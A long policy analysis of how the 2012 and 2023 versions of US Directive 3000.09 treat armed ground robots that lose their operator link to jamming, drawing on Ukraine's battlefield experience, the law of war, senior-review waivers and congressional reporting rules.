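Officials did explain some other changes when civil society groups asked about them. At a briefing that Human Rights Watch attended, for example, one official said the move from "shall" to "will" throughout the text followed the department's style guide. But the group's comparison of the two versions does not discuss the rule on communications, and neither do the annotations by Scharre (2023) in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, which cover only the changes he thought most significant. Because he led the group that drafted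 the 2012 text, his leaving it out is weak evidence that he thought the substance had survived, though he may have just missed the change.

The drafters may have deleted the sentence because they thought it redundant, having added new wording about autonomous modes to the same paragraph. Or they may have wanted to allow weapons that keep fighting through jamming. Horowitz later gave the disruption of remotely piloted systems by electronic warfare in Ukraine as one reason the directive needed updating. Redundancy is the more likely explanation, because a weapon designed to choose new targets when jammed still needs senior review, so deleting the sentence would have done very little to help such weapons.

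### How the two versions treat a jammed robot

The table compares the two directives for a ground robot with a lethal gun.

| What the robot does after losing its link | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fire until the link returns | No senior review | No senior review |
| Finishes engaging a truck that a soldier selected | No senior review; the lost-link rule expressly allowed it | No senior review; the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows it |
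| Selects new trucks, as its designers intended | Senior review | Senior review |
| Should hold fire, but a software weakness could make it switch to another truck | Broke the design rule, and probably needed senior review if left unfixed | No senior review; the Army must reduce such errors to "acceptable levels" |
| Selects drones that attack it | Senior review | Exempt only if an operator can still stop it, which is doubtful |

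The 2023 text deals with deliberate selection through the exemption in 1.2.d.(1). A semi-autonomous weapon loses that exemption if it has "any modes of operation" meant to be autonomous. A setting that let the roadside gun shoot any armed pickup after 30 seconds without a link would be such a mode, even if the setting were never used.

On this point the new wording is broader than the old rule. It applies to crewed vehicles as well as robots, whatever triggers the autonomous mode. An Army office could not avoid review by having the gun start choosing targets when the soldier's screen broke or when too many trucks appeared at once.

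The "must" in the lost-link rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons, so it did not prohibit a robot built to choose new targets. Such a robot was an autonomous weapon, and under both versions senior officials could approve it if it met the review's requirements.

They would have to decide whether the design allowed appropriate human judgment, and an argument by Horowitz suggests that it could. He imagines a missile with AI targeting, launched where communications do not work. A commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has launched the missile, so in his view human judgment has already taken place, even though nobody can call the missile back. A lieutenant who studied the road and switched on the robot's lost-link mode could make the same claim. The comparison is not very persuasive, because a missile's flight is soon over, while a robot could wait beside the road for days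 as the traffic changed from militia trucks to refugees, and nobody could send it that information.

### Ending an engagement or asking for help

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) could also substitute for the lost-link rule. It says that a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or obtain more operator input. Such a robot cannot receive input while its link is down, so it has to end the engagement.

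The 2012 directive had a similar paragraph. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) interpreted it as extending human judgment beyond the design stage, to which the directive mostly confined it. Jamming prevents that later judgment. The 2012 paragraph required a weapon only to "seek" operator input. Read literally, this allowed a robot to send a request over a dead radio, get no answer and carry on. The 2023 version changed "seek" to "obtain", which closes this loophole whether or not the drafters had jamming in mind.

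The paragraph does not replace the lost-link rule, though, because it depends on what the commander intended. It does not require a robot to stop when its radio fails if the robot can still hit the selected pickup on the right stretch of road before dawn. If the commander wanted the robot to go on to other pickups, shooting them would also be consistent with that intention. The paragraph limits how a robot carries out an engagement, whereas the deleted sentence limited which targets it could engage at all. The 2012 directive contained both, which suggests that its drafters did not think the general duty was enough.

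If a selected formation of tanks scatters among others of the same model, an operator with a working link could select the right ones again. Without a link, the robot ought to stop under 1.2.a.(1)(b), provided its software can detect that it has lost track of the selected tanks.

### Jamming as a cause of failure

Because the definition of failure includes jamming, the Army must plan and test for it. It must also train operators to understand how a weapon's autonomy behaves under enemy action. This training is very important because the screen in the control vehicle cannot show the status of a robot that has stopped transmitting, so soldiers must already know whether its gun will have stopped firing.

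None of this was new in 2023, since the 2012 glossary also listed jamming and degraded communications. The definition does not forbid any particular response to jamming. The directive aims to reduce *unintended* engagements, and if a commander has set the robot to attack any armed pickup after the link fails, such an attack is not unintended. The failure rules help with robots that malfunction when jammed, but they do not restrict behavior that the designers planned.

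### When a supervised gun loses its supervisor

A robot that shoots down attacking drones is a special case because the 2023 directive exempts operator-supervised guns that defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets. The exemption depends on supervision, but the supervisor may be two kilometers away with a jammed radio link.

Breaking Defense considered a similar problem in 2023 with air defenses that people supervise over a network. It reported that the new rule still allows the weapon to fire if the network goes down and nobody is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if a technical fault sets the weapon off.

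That reading seems to conflict with the directive's glossary. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it in time, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and jamming can cause a failure under the glossary's definition. If a jammed robot keeps choosing drones to shoot at while its operator cannot stop it, it does not seem to be operator-supervised at that moment, and the Army would have a weak claim to the exemption.

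Designers could solve the problem by making the gun cease fire whenever the link drops, but the robot would then be defenseless when an attack was most likely. They could also post a soldier nearby with a separate means of shutting the gun down, but that would defeat much of the purpose of using a robot. Or the Army could submit the gun for senior review. The directive does not specify how long an interruption must last before supervision ends. A strict limit would rule out almost any radio, because all radios occasionally drop out for a fraction of a second.

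### What the deletion changed

The deletion removed a safeguard for robots that are supposed to hold fire, but changed almost nothing for robots designed to choose new targets.

Suppose a soldier selects an armed pickup and the link then fails. The pickup passes behind a parked bus, a farmer's truck comes out on the other side, and the tracking software follows the truck instead. The robot is still semi-autonomous under both definitions, because they depend on intention and nobody intended it to choose a target. But the 2012 rule required engineers to design the robot so that it would not engage an unselected truck when its link was down, whatever anyone intended. One could argue that a tracking error is not "selecting" a target. No design would have prevented every such error, but the rule still gave engineers a specific fault to look for.

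The safeguard requirement also affected approval. Paragraph 4.d of the 2012 directive required senior review for autonomous *or semi-autonomous* weapons that fell outside the permitted uses. A semi-autonomous gun on a robot without the lost-link safeguard arguably fell outside them, so the Army would have had to add the safeguard or go to the three officials for review. Paragraph 4.d could also be read as covering how the Army meant to use a weapon, not how it was built. On that reading, the gun broke the safeguard rule but did not trigger senior review. The 2023 directive requires senior review only for autonomous weapons, so a semi-autonomous gun without the safeguard goes through the Army's ordinary approval process.

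Testing has also become less clear-cut. Under the old rule, a tester could select one truck as the target, jam the robot's radio link and drive a second truck past it. If the robot tried to shoot the second truck, it had breached the rule. The same test is still possible, and the directive's general requirement for realistic trials is a good reason to run it. But the tester now has to work out whether the robot was designed to fire on the second truck, which would require senior review, or did so because of a failure, which the Army may tolerate at an acceptable rate. The answer depends on design documents and on what people at the program office say they intended.

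Officials must record why a weapon is exempt from senior review. A careful official would include how the weapon behaves when it loses its radio link, but the directive does not require this. An engineer or contractor who reads the 2023 text without knowing its history could easily miss the issue of lost links, because the word "jamming" appears only in a glossary entry.

A lost-link rule that readers must infer from the directive is also easier to remove by accident than one stated explicitly. The White House's June 2026 order to update the directive also requires the Pentagon to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid update, including any change that would curtail human judgment over the use of force. If the directive had an explicit lost-link rule, anyone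 comparing the old and new texts could see that it had been deleted. With the current wording, a drafter could shorten the phrase about "any modes of operation" for an unrelated reason and, perhaps without noticing, remove the main protection against jammed robots choosing their own targets.

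## Will jamming push armed ground robots towards choosing their own targets?

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to make ground robots depend less on their operators. Some analysts expect that the robots will end up choosing their own targets as a result. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Enemies will jam the links between armed robots and their operators.
2. A robot that cannot fire without a link is useless when jammed.
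3. Rival armies will therefore accept robots that choose their own targets.
4. The United States will have to accept them too.

### Who makes the argument

In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, argues that commanders may soon feel that taking humans out of the loop is "a practical necessity" and may not wait for formal approval. He adds that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others "will feel compelled to automate their own defenses". He means this as a warning, and wants the Pentagon to spell out when humans can leave the loop, especially where the enemy is jamming.

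Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects that if Russia found a cheap way to block Ukraine's satellite links, Ukraine would work hard on fully autonomous ground robots and "probably crack the problem at scale". He was speaking to Noone (2026) for *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*. The obstacle Noone discusses next is crossing churned-up ground, so the prediction may be as much about autonomous driving as about autonomous shooting.

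Officials have been more guarded. Horowitz cited electronic warfare in Ukraine as a reason to update Directive 3000.09, a much weaker claim than saying that robots must choose targets. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack, but officials there have indicated that the government is discussing looser rules with defense companies. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

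The officers closest to armed ground robots have mostly argued against letting them choose their own targets. Coffman said in 2020 that the US Army did not want the machine to decide. Ukrainian officials said in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that a soldier must control and coordinate everything that happens in war.

### How much will enemies jam?

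Enemies will certainly try to jam armed robots. It is less certain that they can keep a robot cut off for long.

Noone reports that conventional radio links to ground robots are easy to jam, which for years helped confine the robots to carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. Ukraine's growing stock of Starlink satellite terminals changed that. Operators can now keep a reliable link for much longer, partly because Starlink switches rapidly between high-band frequencies. Tollast calls Starlink "not impervious" to jamming, but Russia's existing Starlink jammers are expensive and as big as a truck, and Ukrainian drone crews have repeatedly destroyed them. A jammer has to transmit powerfully to work, which reveals its position.

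Jamming on this pattern would be intermittent, lasting until someone found and hit the jammer. A robot might lose contact with its operator for ten minutes or an afternoon, but probably not for a whole campaign. That could change soon, because Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block Starlink.

An army can also lose a commercial link without being jammed. In February 2026 Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals, which gave Ukraine an advantage. The US Army is less likely to be cut off by an American company, but it would be unwise to rely on one supplier for the link to every armed robot.

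### What Ukraine's armed robots do

The best-documented case is a Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a machine gun, which held a road intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Its operator sat about 10 kilometers away, five times the distance at which US soldiers controlled their robots at Fort Carson. Drones overhead watched for Russian movement. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired the gun, according to the Ukrainian officials who spoke to Washington Technology. They said the intersection was under constant attack and that no Ukrainians died there.

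Operators used a similar arrangement to kill a five-man Russian squad north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk region. They controlled three aerial drones and two ground robots with large-caliber machine guns, Noone reports. In both cases people chose the targets, and they had a much better view than a camera on the robot could give them.

NC13, the unit that held the intersection, specializes in attack and has since grown. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), an interview with its commander, Mykola "Makar" Zinkevych, credits the unit with more than 60 assault and special operations in nine months. The unit also sent robots into the Russian rear on 103 sabotage missions. Together, these come to about 18 operations a month.

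Most Ukrainian ground robots are still used for supply and evacuation. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* gives the defense ministry's count of more than 203,000 such missions in 2026. That count excludes armed missions, and there seem to be no public figures for how many of those there are, how often their links fail, or what share of their fire comes from a remote operator. In the engagements that officials and reporters have described in detail, all of the fire came from a remote operator. These accounts are biased, because units publicize their successes and a robot that was jammed and never fired is less likely to be reported.

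These robots also fail for reasons other than losing the link. A supply robot nicknamed "Dream" set out with its pilot 40 kilometers away and a reconnaissance drone overhead, controlled from a separate command post. Halfway along the route it had to stop because an enemy drone was near, and about an hour later it was burning, DW reports. In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the attack, but thinks the next 28 might get through. Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that the practical obstacles to a fully robotic front line included batteries, ammunition and operator training. Software that chose targets would not help a robot with a flat battery, and it would do little to protect a robot from an attacking drone unless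 the robot's gun could hit the drone.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI in Ukraine improves particular functions, such as recognizing targets, tracking them and navigating the last stretch of a flight, but does not make whole systems autonomous. These are mainly functions of aerial drones. Ukraine will make more than 7 million aerial drones this year, against a goal of 50,000 ground robots, according to Washington Monthly (2026).

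### Homing on a target and choosing one

When a drone is reported to have "attacked without a link", a person has usually picked the target and the drone only finishes the attack, but the phrase can also describe a drone that chose its own target. In Kyiv Post's *'Belgorod? Easily'*, a Ukrainian soldier describes the first case with an attack drone called the Bulava. He guides it onto the target and accelerates. The signal may drop at around 300 meters, but the drone still tries to continue. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, it would fly those last 300 meters alone in about 11 seconds.

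Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, relied on the same idea. The drones could correct their flight after losing the signal, but operators selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security. Such a weapon is still semi-autonomous under the US directive, and it directly counters jamming, because the link to a low-flying drone often fails at the end of the flight.

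There is much less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. One main case is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has called it an autonomous weapon, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The other is the test that prompted Mako's article. Around mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

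If the account is true, software could already do this in the air two years ago, and Ukraine did not make it normal practice. Tom's Hardware reported that one academic inferred the test had shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. That is a guess, and Ukraine may instead have held back because of the law, its allies' opinion or a shortage of equipment.

Homing transfers only partly to a ground robot with a gun, because a tracker that follows one pickup doesn't help when a different one arrives. But it transfers well to ground robots that blow themselves up. Zinkevych said that destroying a dugout and the infantry in it would take up to eight people, and that his unit sent two explosive robots instead. Because a dugout doesn't move, a robot that loses its link after an operator selects one needs software that can drive there, but it doesn't need to choose a target. So for much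 of NC13's work, jamming creates a demand for better driving software.

### Ways to keep a person choosing

An army that worries about jamming has several options short of letting the robot choose its targets, and it can combine them.

| Method | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber-optic cable | Carries video and commands where no radio jammer can reach them | The cable can snag or snap, and the robot has to carry it and avoid driving over it |
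| Satellite terminal | Gives a long-range link that is harder to jam than ordinary radio | Needs open sky, and the army depends on whoever runs the network |
| Relay drone | Passes signals over hills and trees | Needs another crew, and the enemy can shoot it down |
| Mesh radio | Lets each vehicle pass on the others' messages, so that one blocked path is not fatal | Adds delay at each step and more transmitters for the enemy to find |
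| Directional radio | Concentrates the signal towards the operator and ignores much of the jamming | Must stay pointed at a vehicle that is moving and bouncing |
| Shorter control distance | Makes the operator's signal stronger at the robot | Brings the crew closer to enemy fire |
| Self-driving with fire withheld | Lets the robot keep watching, or drive to where the link returns | Leaves the gun silent while the jamming lasts |
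| Selecting a specific target group in advance | Lets the robot attack particular targets after the link fails | The information ages, and it works only on targets that someone has already found |

Controlling a robot by cable is the most complete protection against jamming, and both armies in Ukraine already fly attack drones this way. Cable suits a robot that drives to one position and stays there, like the one at the intersection, but it is much less suitable for a robot weaving through a village beside tanks, because any tracked vehicle that crosses the cable may cut it.

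Moving the control vehicle closer or changing the robot's antenna can greatly reduce the effect of jamming. On open ground, a jammer 500 meters from the robot produces a signal there 16 times stronger than that of an equally powerful control vehicle 2,000 meters away. Moving the vehicle to 1,000 meters from the robot cuts that ratio to four to one. If the vehicle stayed at 2,000 meters but the robot had an antenna that received 100 times better from the crew's direction than from the jammer's, the robot would receive the commands about six times more strongly than the jamming. The antenna doesn't help if the jammer is in the same direction as the crew.

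Relay drones already carry control signals in Ukraine. Operators of the Bulava drone communicate with it through a larger drone, the M2R, which extends their reach behind Russian lines and lets the command post watch live and decide whether to strike. To run ground robots this way, an army would have to keep a relay in the air all the time, in any weather, while Russian or Chinese drone hunters looked for it.

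Choosing a target group in advance goes further, because the robot can then fire with no link at all, but it depends on fresh information. If a tank formation moves off at 20 km/h just after the soldier selects it, in 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometers, an area of about 140 square kilometers. A robot that searched that whole area for tanks would be close to choosing its own targets, whatever its orders. The method therefore works for a column that a drone saw two minutes ago, but some time after that the soldier's choice of target becomes a legal fiction.

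A jammed robot that holds its fire can still block a road, record what passes and absorb shots that would otherwise hit a crewed vehicle. It also rarely fights alone, and the soldiers who sent it will have mortars, missiles and drones, some of which may still work despite the jamming.

Jamming could still push the Army towards robots that choose their own targets. An enemy who learns that jamming disarms the robots will jam at the start of every assault, and may cut the cable and shoot down the relay in the same few minutes. The robots would then be unable to fire when the soldiers beside them most needed support. The Army could post armed soldiers nearby as a backup, but it wants robots largely so that it can post fewer people. General Andriy Biletskyi, whose corps includes NC13, has argued that units using ground robots could reduce their front-line infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026,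 and eventually by up to 80%, the Lowy Institute reports. A 30% cut would leave plenty of soldiers to cover for a jammed robot, but an 80% cut may not, and the pressure to let the robot fire on its own would then be much stronger.

### Why the ground is harder than the air or sea

Software that chooses targets works best where almost everything it detects is a target, which is why a ship's defensive gun is the easy case. An anti-ship weapon searches a flat surface with few vessels, most of them known types. It makes sense that armed jet skis are among the American projects Just Security mentions as possible future autonomous weapons.

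Soldiers on land often operate among civilians. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defense analyst who first reported the 45-day defense, told Washington Technology that Ukrainian forces still operate among children and elderly people. She said that giving ground robots the ability to decide to kill would be "a very dangerous development" and that Ukrainians oppose it.

Enemy soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and in ground combat this happens at close range and often without warning. NC13 captured Russian troops in one of its first robotic assaults. A person watching the video could see that the men were giving up. Software trained to shoot at people in Russian uniform would have had to recognize surrender through smoke from a raised arm, a dropped rifle or a piece of white cloth.

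General-purpose AI does badly at a simpler version of this task. The American company Vals AI gave leading systems pictures of battle scenes and found that they marked civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). One comparison gave 14 systems an AI-generated image containing wounded people and medics. Such systems would be trained further before being put in control of a weapon, and purpose-built recognition software may do better. But the test covers whether a person is a lawful target, the judgment that matters here, while most published work on recognition covers only what an object is.

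Clutter hides targets from both people and software, and aided target recognition makes many errors even when the link works. Telling friend from enemy is a separate problem, which jamming makes worse. Crews avoid shooting their own side partly because they receive friendly positions by radio. The jamming that cuts a robot off from its operator can also block the update that a friendly platoon has moved into the wood in front of it. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so in that war correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 would not establish which side it belonged to.

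These difficulties apply fully to targeting people but less to targeting armored vehicles, because few civilians drive tanks. Many of the difficulties would not arise if a robot fired only at tanks, in an area that civilians had left and friendly forces were avoiding, and the serious legal argument centers on this case.

### The law of war

Three rules of the law of war are most relevant here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong.

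People who think bounded autonomous fire can be lawful argue that these rules bind commanders, who can follow them before the robot fires. For example, a captain might know from drone video that a valley holds enemy tanks and no civilians, and send in a robot that can engage only tanks, only in that valley and only for 20 minutes. On this view, she has met the duty of distinction by choosing a class of object that is military by nature, and she has judged proportionality by considering who else could be in the valley. Her precautions are the limits on place, time and target. Her alternative may be an artillery barrage, which is lawful and needs no link but cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The robot has no crew at risk, so it can wait for a clear view and hold fire when its software has low confidence in a target. Banning the robot but allowing the barrage would therefore, on this view,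 lead to more civilian deaths.

The US government shares the general view behind this argument, that existing humanitarian law is enough. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the US wants something more like guidelines than a treaty, and that Russia, India and Turkey agree.

Those who want a treaty reply that the rules call for judgment about a situation that keeps changing. A tank's crew can surrender by climbing out with hands raised. A bus full of evacuees can stop beside the tank, and whether the harm would then be "excessive" is a moral comparison that nobody knows how to express as a number. Mako, who does not want a total ban, agrees that the law requires human judgment on all three tests and that fast data processing is no substitute. He also worries about who would be held responsible afterwards, since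 it could be the engineer, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. A robot with no link may leave no operator's log or video to help decide this. Designers could reduce that problem by making the robot record everything on board, but someone would have to recover the recording.

The case for a treaty is strongest on precaution. The duty to call off an attack continues until the weapon strikes, and a jammed robot cannot receive a message that refugees have entered the area. Defenders of such robots can answer that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But shells and missiles land quickly, so the comparison supports only a robot that acts alone for a few minutes. Letting a robot fire at tanks within bounds that tight looks legally defensible, but it would be of limited use against an enemy who can jam all day.

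The two sides are closer on this case than their slogans suggest. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty with two bans, one on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control and one on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons if rules kept them under meaningful human control. The treaty would not automatically ban a tank-hunting robot. The two sides disagree about whether the captain still has meaningful control of the robot once the link is down, and Human Rights Watch would probably say that she does not.

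### Will rivals accept it, and will the United States follow?

No treaty will soon settle whether armed robots may choose their own targets. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement that covers the subject, ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. They told an expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text, but the convention works by consensus.

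In the last hours of the talks, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 in the morning, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). In September, the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement in an earlier draft that humans review targets selected by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Both governments evidently want to keep open the option of letting AI select targets without human review.

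Keeping the option open is weaker evidence than using it, though. Russia may already have accepted software that selects targets on an aerial drone, the V2U. But there seems to be no confirmed case of either side in Ukraine fielding a ground robot that does so, even though the war has heavy jamming, thousands of robots and strong incentives to try. The expectation that rivals will accept autonomy is therefore fairly well supported for aerial drones but still a guess for ground robots.

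Even if Russia or China fielded such robots, the US Army could respond with artillery, drones or decoys instead of copying them. It also has more money than Ukraine for cables, relays and satellite links. Mako describes the American choice as between speeding up its own autonomy and relying more on teams of people and machines, which would make it easier to fight alongside allies.

Treaty supporters add that the argument from rivalry also supports a treaty. If each side would automate only because it expects the other to, a rule binding both would remove that reason. This is a fair point, but such a rule would be very hard to check. Changing one setting can be enough to let a robot fire without waiting for an operator, and inspectors couldn't see that change in satellite images.

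Speed is a better reason than jamming to expect the United States to follow. If an enemy robot can find a target and shoot within a second, a robot whose operator needs five seconds to approve each shot will lose to it even with a perfect link. That pressure is strongest in defense against drones and missiles, where US policy already exempts many supervised weapons from senior review. It is weaker for a robot hunting tanks, because the side that is better hidden and sees the other first usually has more than a second to fire.

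### The weakest premise, and what would settle it

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a robot is useless if it cannot fire without a link. Jamming doesn't always mean losing the link, because an army can shorten it, strengthen it or replace it with a cable. A robot that does lose its link can still be useful, for example by destroying a target that a soldier chose before the jamming started. The claim becomes more plausible as armies put fewer infantry around their robots, so it may be truer in ten years than it is now.

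Jamming will probably push ground robots first towards driving themselves, then towards tracking and attacking targets that people have selected. If the robots start choosing ground targets themselves, they will most likely begin with a mode that fires only at armored vehicles, for a short time, in an area without civilians.

The war in Ukraine may test the forecast that jamming will push armed ground robots towards choosing their own targets. Suppose Russia gets its cheap Starlink jammer and uses it along the whole front. If Ukrainian units switch to cables and relay drones, and operators are still choosing the guns' targets a year later, the forecast will have failed under nearly ideal conditions for it. If Ukraine lifts its ban on autonomous targeting of people, and its machine-gun robots routinely select and shoot Russian soldiers while cut off from their operators, the forecast will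 look right, at least for a country fighting for survival. Another unconfirmed test by a drone company would not show much either way.

In the United States, a sign of this shift would be an Army requirement or contract for a ground robot that engages *new* targets after losing its link. Contracts for self-driving or for guns that shoot down drones would not count. The Army's August 2025 request for a cheaper robot did not clearly call for that capability.

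## Who reviews, waives and can rewrite the rules?

If the Army ordered a ground robot that picks new targets after losing contact with its operator, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon does not seem to have ever publicly named a weapon that went through this review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review, and the defense secretary can rewrite the directive that requires it without needing a vote in Congress.

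### The record of the senior review

In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon issued the first directive, a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, chiefly a high degree of autonomy and the power to kill, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that did.

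It is at least as likely that programs had not yet reached the review, which begins only at formal development. Even in 2023, the most advanced autonomous weapon programs were still experiments, according to the same article. The 2012 directive also did not require purchasing officials to record whether a weapon needed review, so a program could have missed it because nobody checked. The statement did not mean that the US military had no autonomous weapons, because supervised defenses such as the Phalanx were exempt from review.

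After revising the directive in January 2023, the Pentagon stopped disclosing even that much. Campaigners against autonomous weapons asked that month how the department had used the review, and officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons. A spokesperson gave the same answer in September, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, said there were "lots of conversations" about different systems, and that a new working group would help program offices find out whether their weapons needed review.

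An unnamed defense expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that the department had started the review process but that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review by then, though the expert may have meant only the working group's early advice. The statement does not show whether the three officials had approved or refused anything.

Little information has become public since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

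Some of this secrecy is defensible, because an enemy who knew which robots choose their own targets could build decoys for them. But a yearly count of weapons approved, refused and waived would reveal very little, and in 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that the count was zero.

### Why the robotic combat vehicles fell outside it

The Army's robotic combat vehicles (RCVs) probably never came close to undergoing the senior review, which does not apply until formal development. Most of what the public knows about the RCVs comes from field experiments before that stage.

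Probably no RCV formally entered development before the Army halted the program in May 2025. The vehicles that soldiers tested were prototypes, and the Army dropped the next contract before awarding it. But this is uncertain, because a smaller program can enter development after a preliminary design review, which the Army could hold without announcing it.

A gun that a gunner aims and fires needs no senior review, even when it is entering service, so the date is less important. An RCV would have needed a review only if the Army had planned a mode, not covered by the exemptions, in which software selected targets. The published accounts of the tests do not describe such a mode.

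Starting the review at formal development lets engineers find out cheaply whether an idea works and gives reviewers test results to look at. But an Army office could spend years on a target-selecting robot before anyone outside the Army had to ask whether it should exist. Until then, the safety of the soldiers on the range would depend mainly on ordinary precautions, like the memo that kept the Wingman robot from shooting on the move.

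The Army's shift to cheaper commercial robots could further weaken the early review. If a company develops an armed robot with its own money and the Army buys it finished, there may be no formal development for the officials to approve, so the only review would be the one before fielding. By then the Army might have a contract and trained crews, which would make it harder for the officials to refuse.

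### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The officials who conduct the review can ask for the waiver, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defense policy law.

Suppose a brigade at war loses the links to its robots each time the enemy attacks. It asks for software that would let the roadside gun keep choosing armed pickups as targets by itself when the link is down. Normally the three officials would have to see evidence from realistic tests before soldiers could use the software in combat. With a waiver, the Army could send it to the brigade without waiting for their review. The directive's rules on human judgment, testing, and limits of time and area would still apply, but the three officials would not have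 verified that the gun met them.

Some provision of this kind is sensible, since an enemy may do something nobody planned for. But jamming is a likely reason for an urgent request, and nobody can correct a robot's mistakes while it is jammed. The directive does not define how urgent the need must be.

The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The waiver paragraph in the 2023 directive has no such exception, but the deputy secretary probably still cannot excuse a weapon from legal review. Paragraph 2.9.c separately requires legal reviews, and waiving the senior review does not obviously cancel that requirement. More likely, a waiver means that the three officials no longer have to confirm that the legal review is complete, but the Army must still have it done.

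As with the deleted rule on lost links, the drafters removed a plainly stated safeguard and left readers to infer it from another part of the text, although an explicit exception would have added just one line.

### What Congress gets to know

Congress has responded to the lack of information with three reporting laws, each part of a yearly defense act.

| Law | What the Pentagon must report | When |
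|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act, Section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 act, Section 1066 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 act, Section 1061 | Each waiver, with its rationale, the weapon or technology it covers and how long it should last | Within 30 days |

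The newest law also adds legal reviews to the yearly report. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, covers waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid reporting waivers by reissuing its policy under a new number.

These laws give the defense committees much more information than they give the public. A waiver notice must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but it goes to the committees, which don't have to publish it. It can also arrive up to 30 days after the deputy secretary signs the waiver, and by then the brigade's robots may already have been choosing targets for weeks. None of the three laws gives Congress a new way to stop a weapon, so it would still have to pass another law or withhold money.

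Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but need not tell the committees if it then extends the waiver. They suggest requiring the Pentagon to report extensions and to give regular updates on waivers with no end date. This is a good suggestion because an emergency measure that nobody has to revisit can easily become permanent.

If the Army decides that a robot's anti-drone gun is exempt because it defends an uncrewed vehicle, that decision is not a waiver, and the 30-day notice does not apply.

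### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of 5 December 2026, the Pentagon had not published one, so the 2023 directive was still in force and any changes for ground robots could only be guessed at. The memorandum gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court, so a missed deadline is for the president and the defense secretary to resolve.

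When a new text comes out, it may be incomplete, because the memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. The 2024 law would still require the Pentagon to tell the defense committees what it had changed in the directive and why.

The memorandum gives the drafters somewhat conflicting aims. The new directive must be consistent with a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who finds the senior review slow could call it such a barrier. But the same policy requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed.

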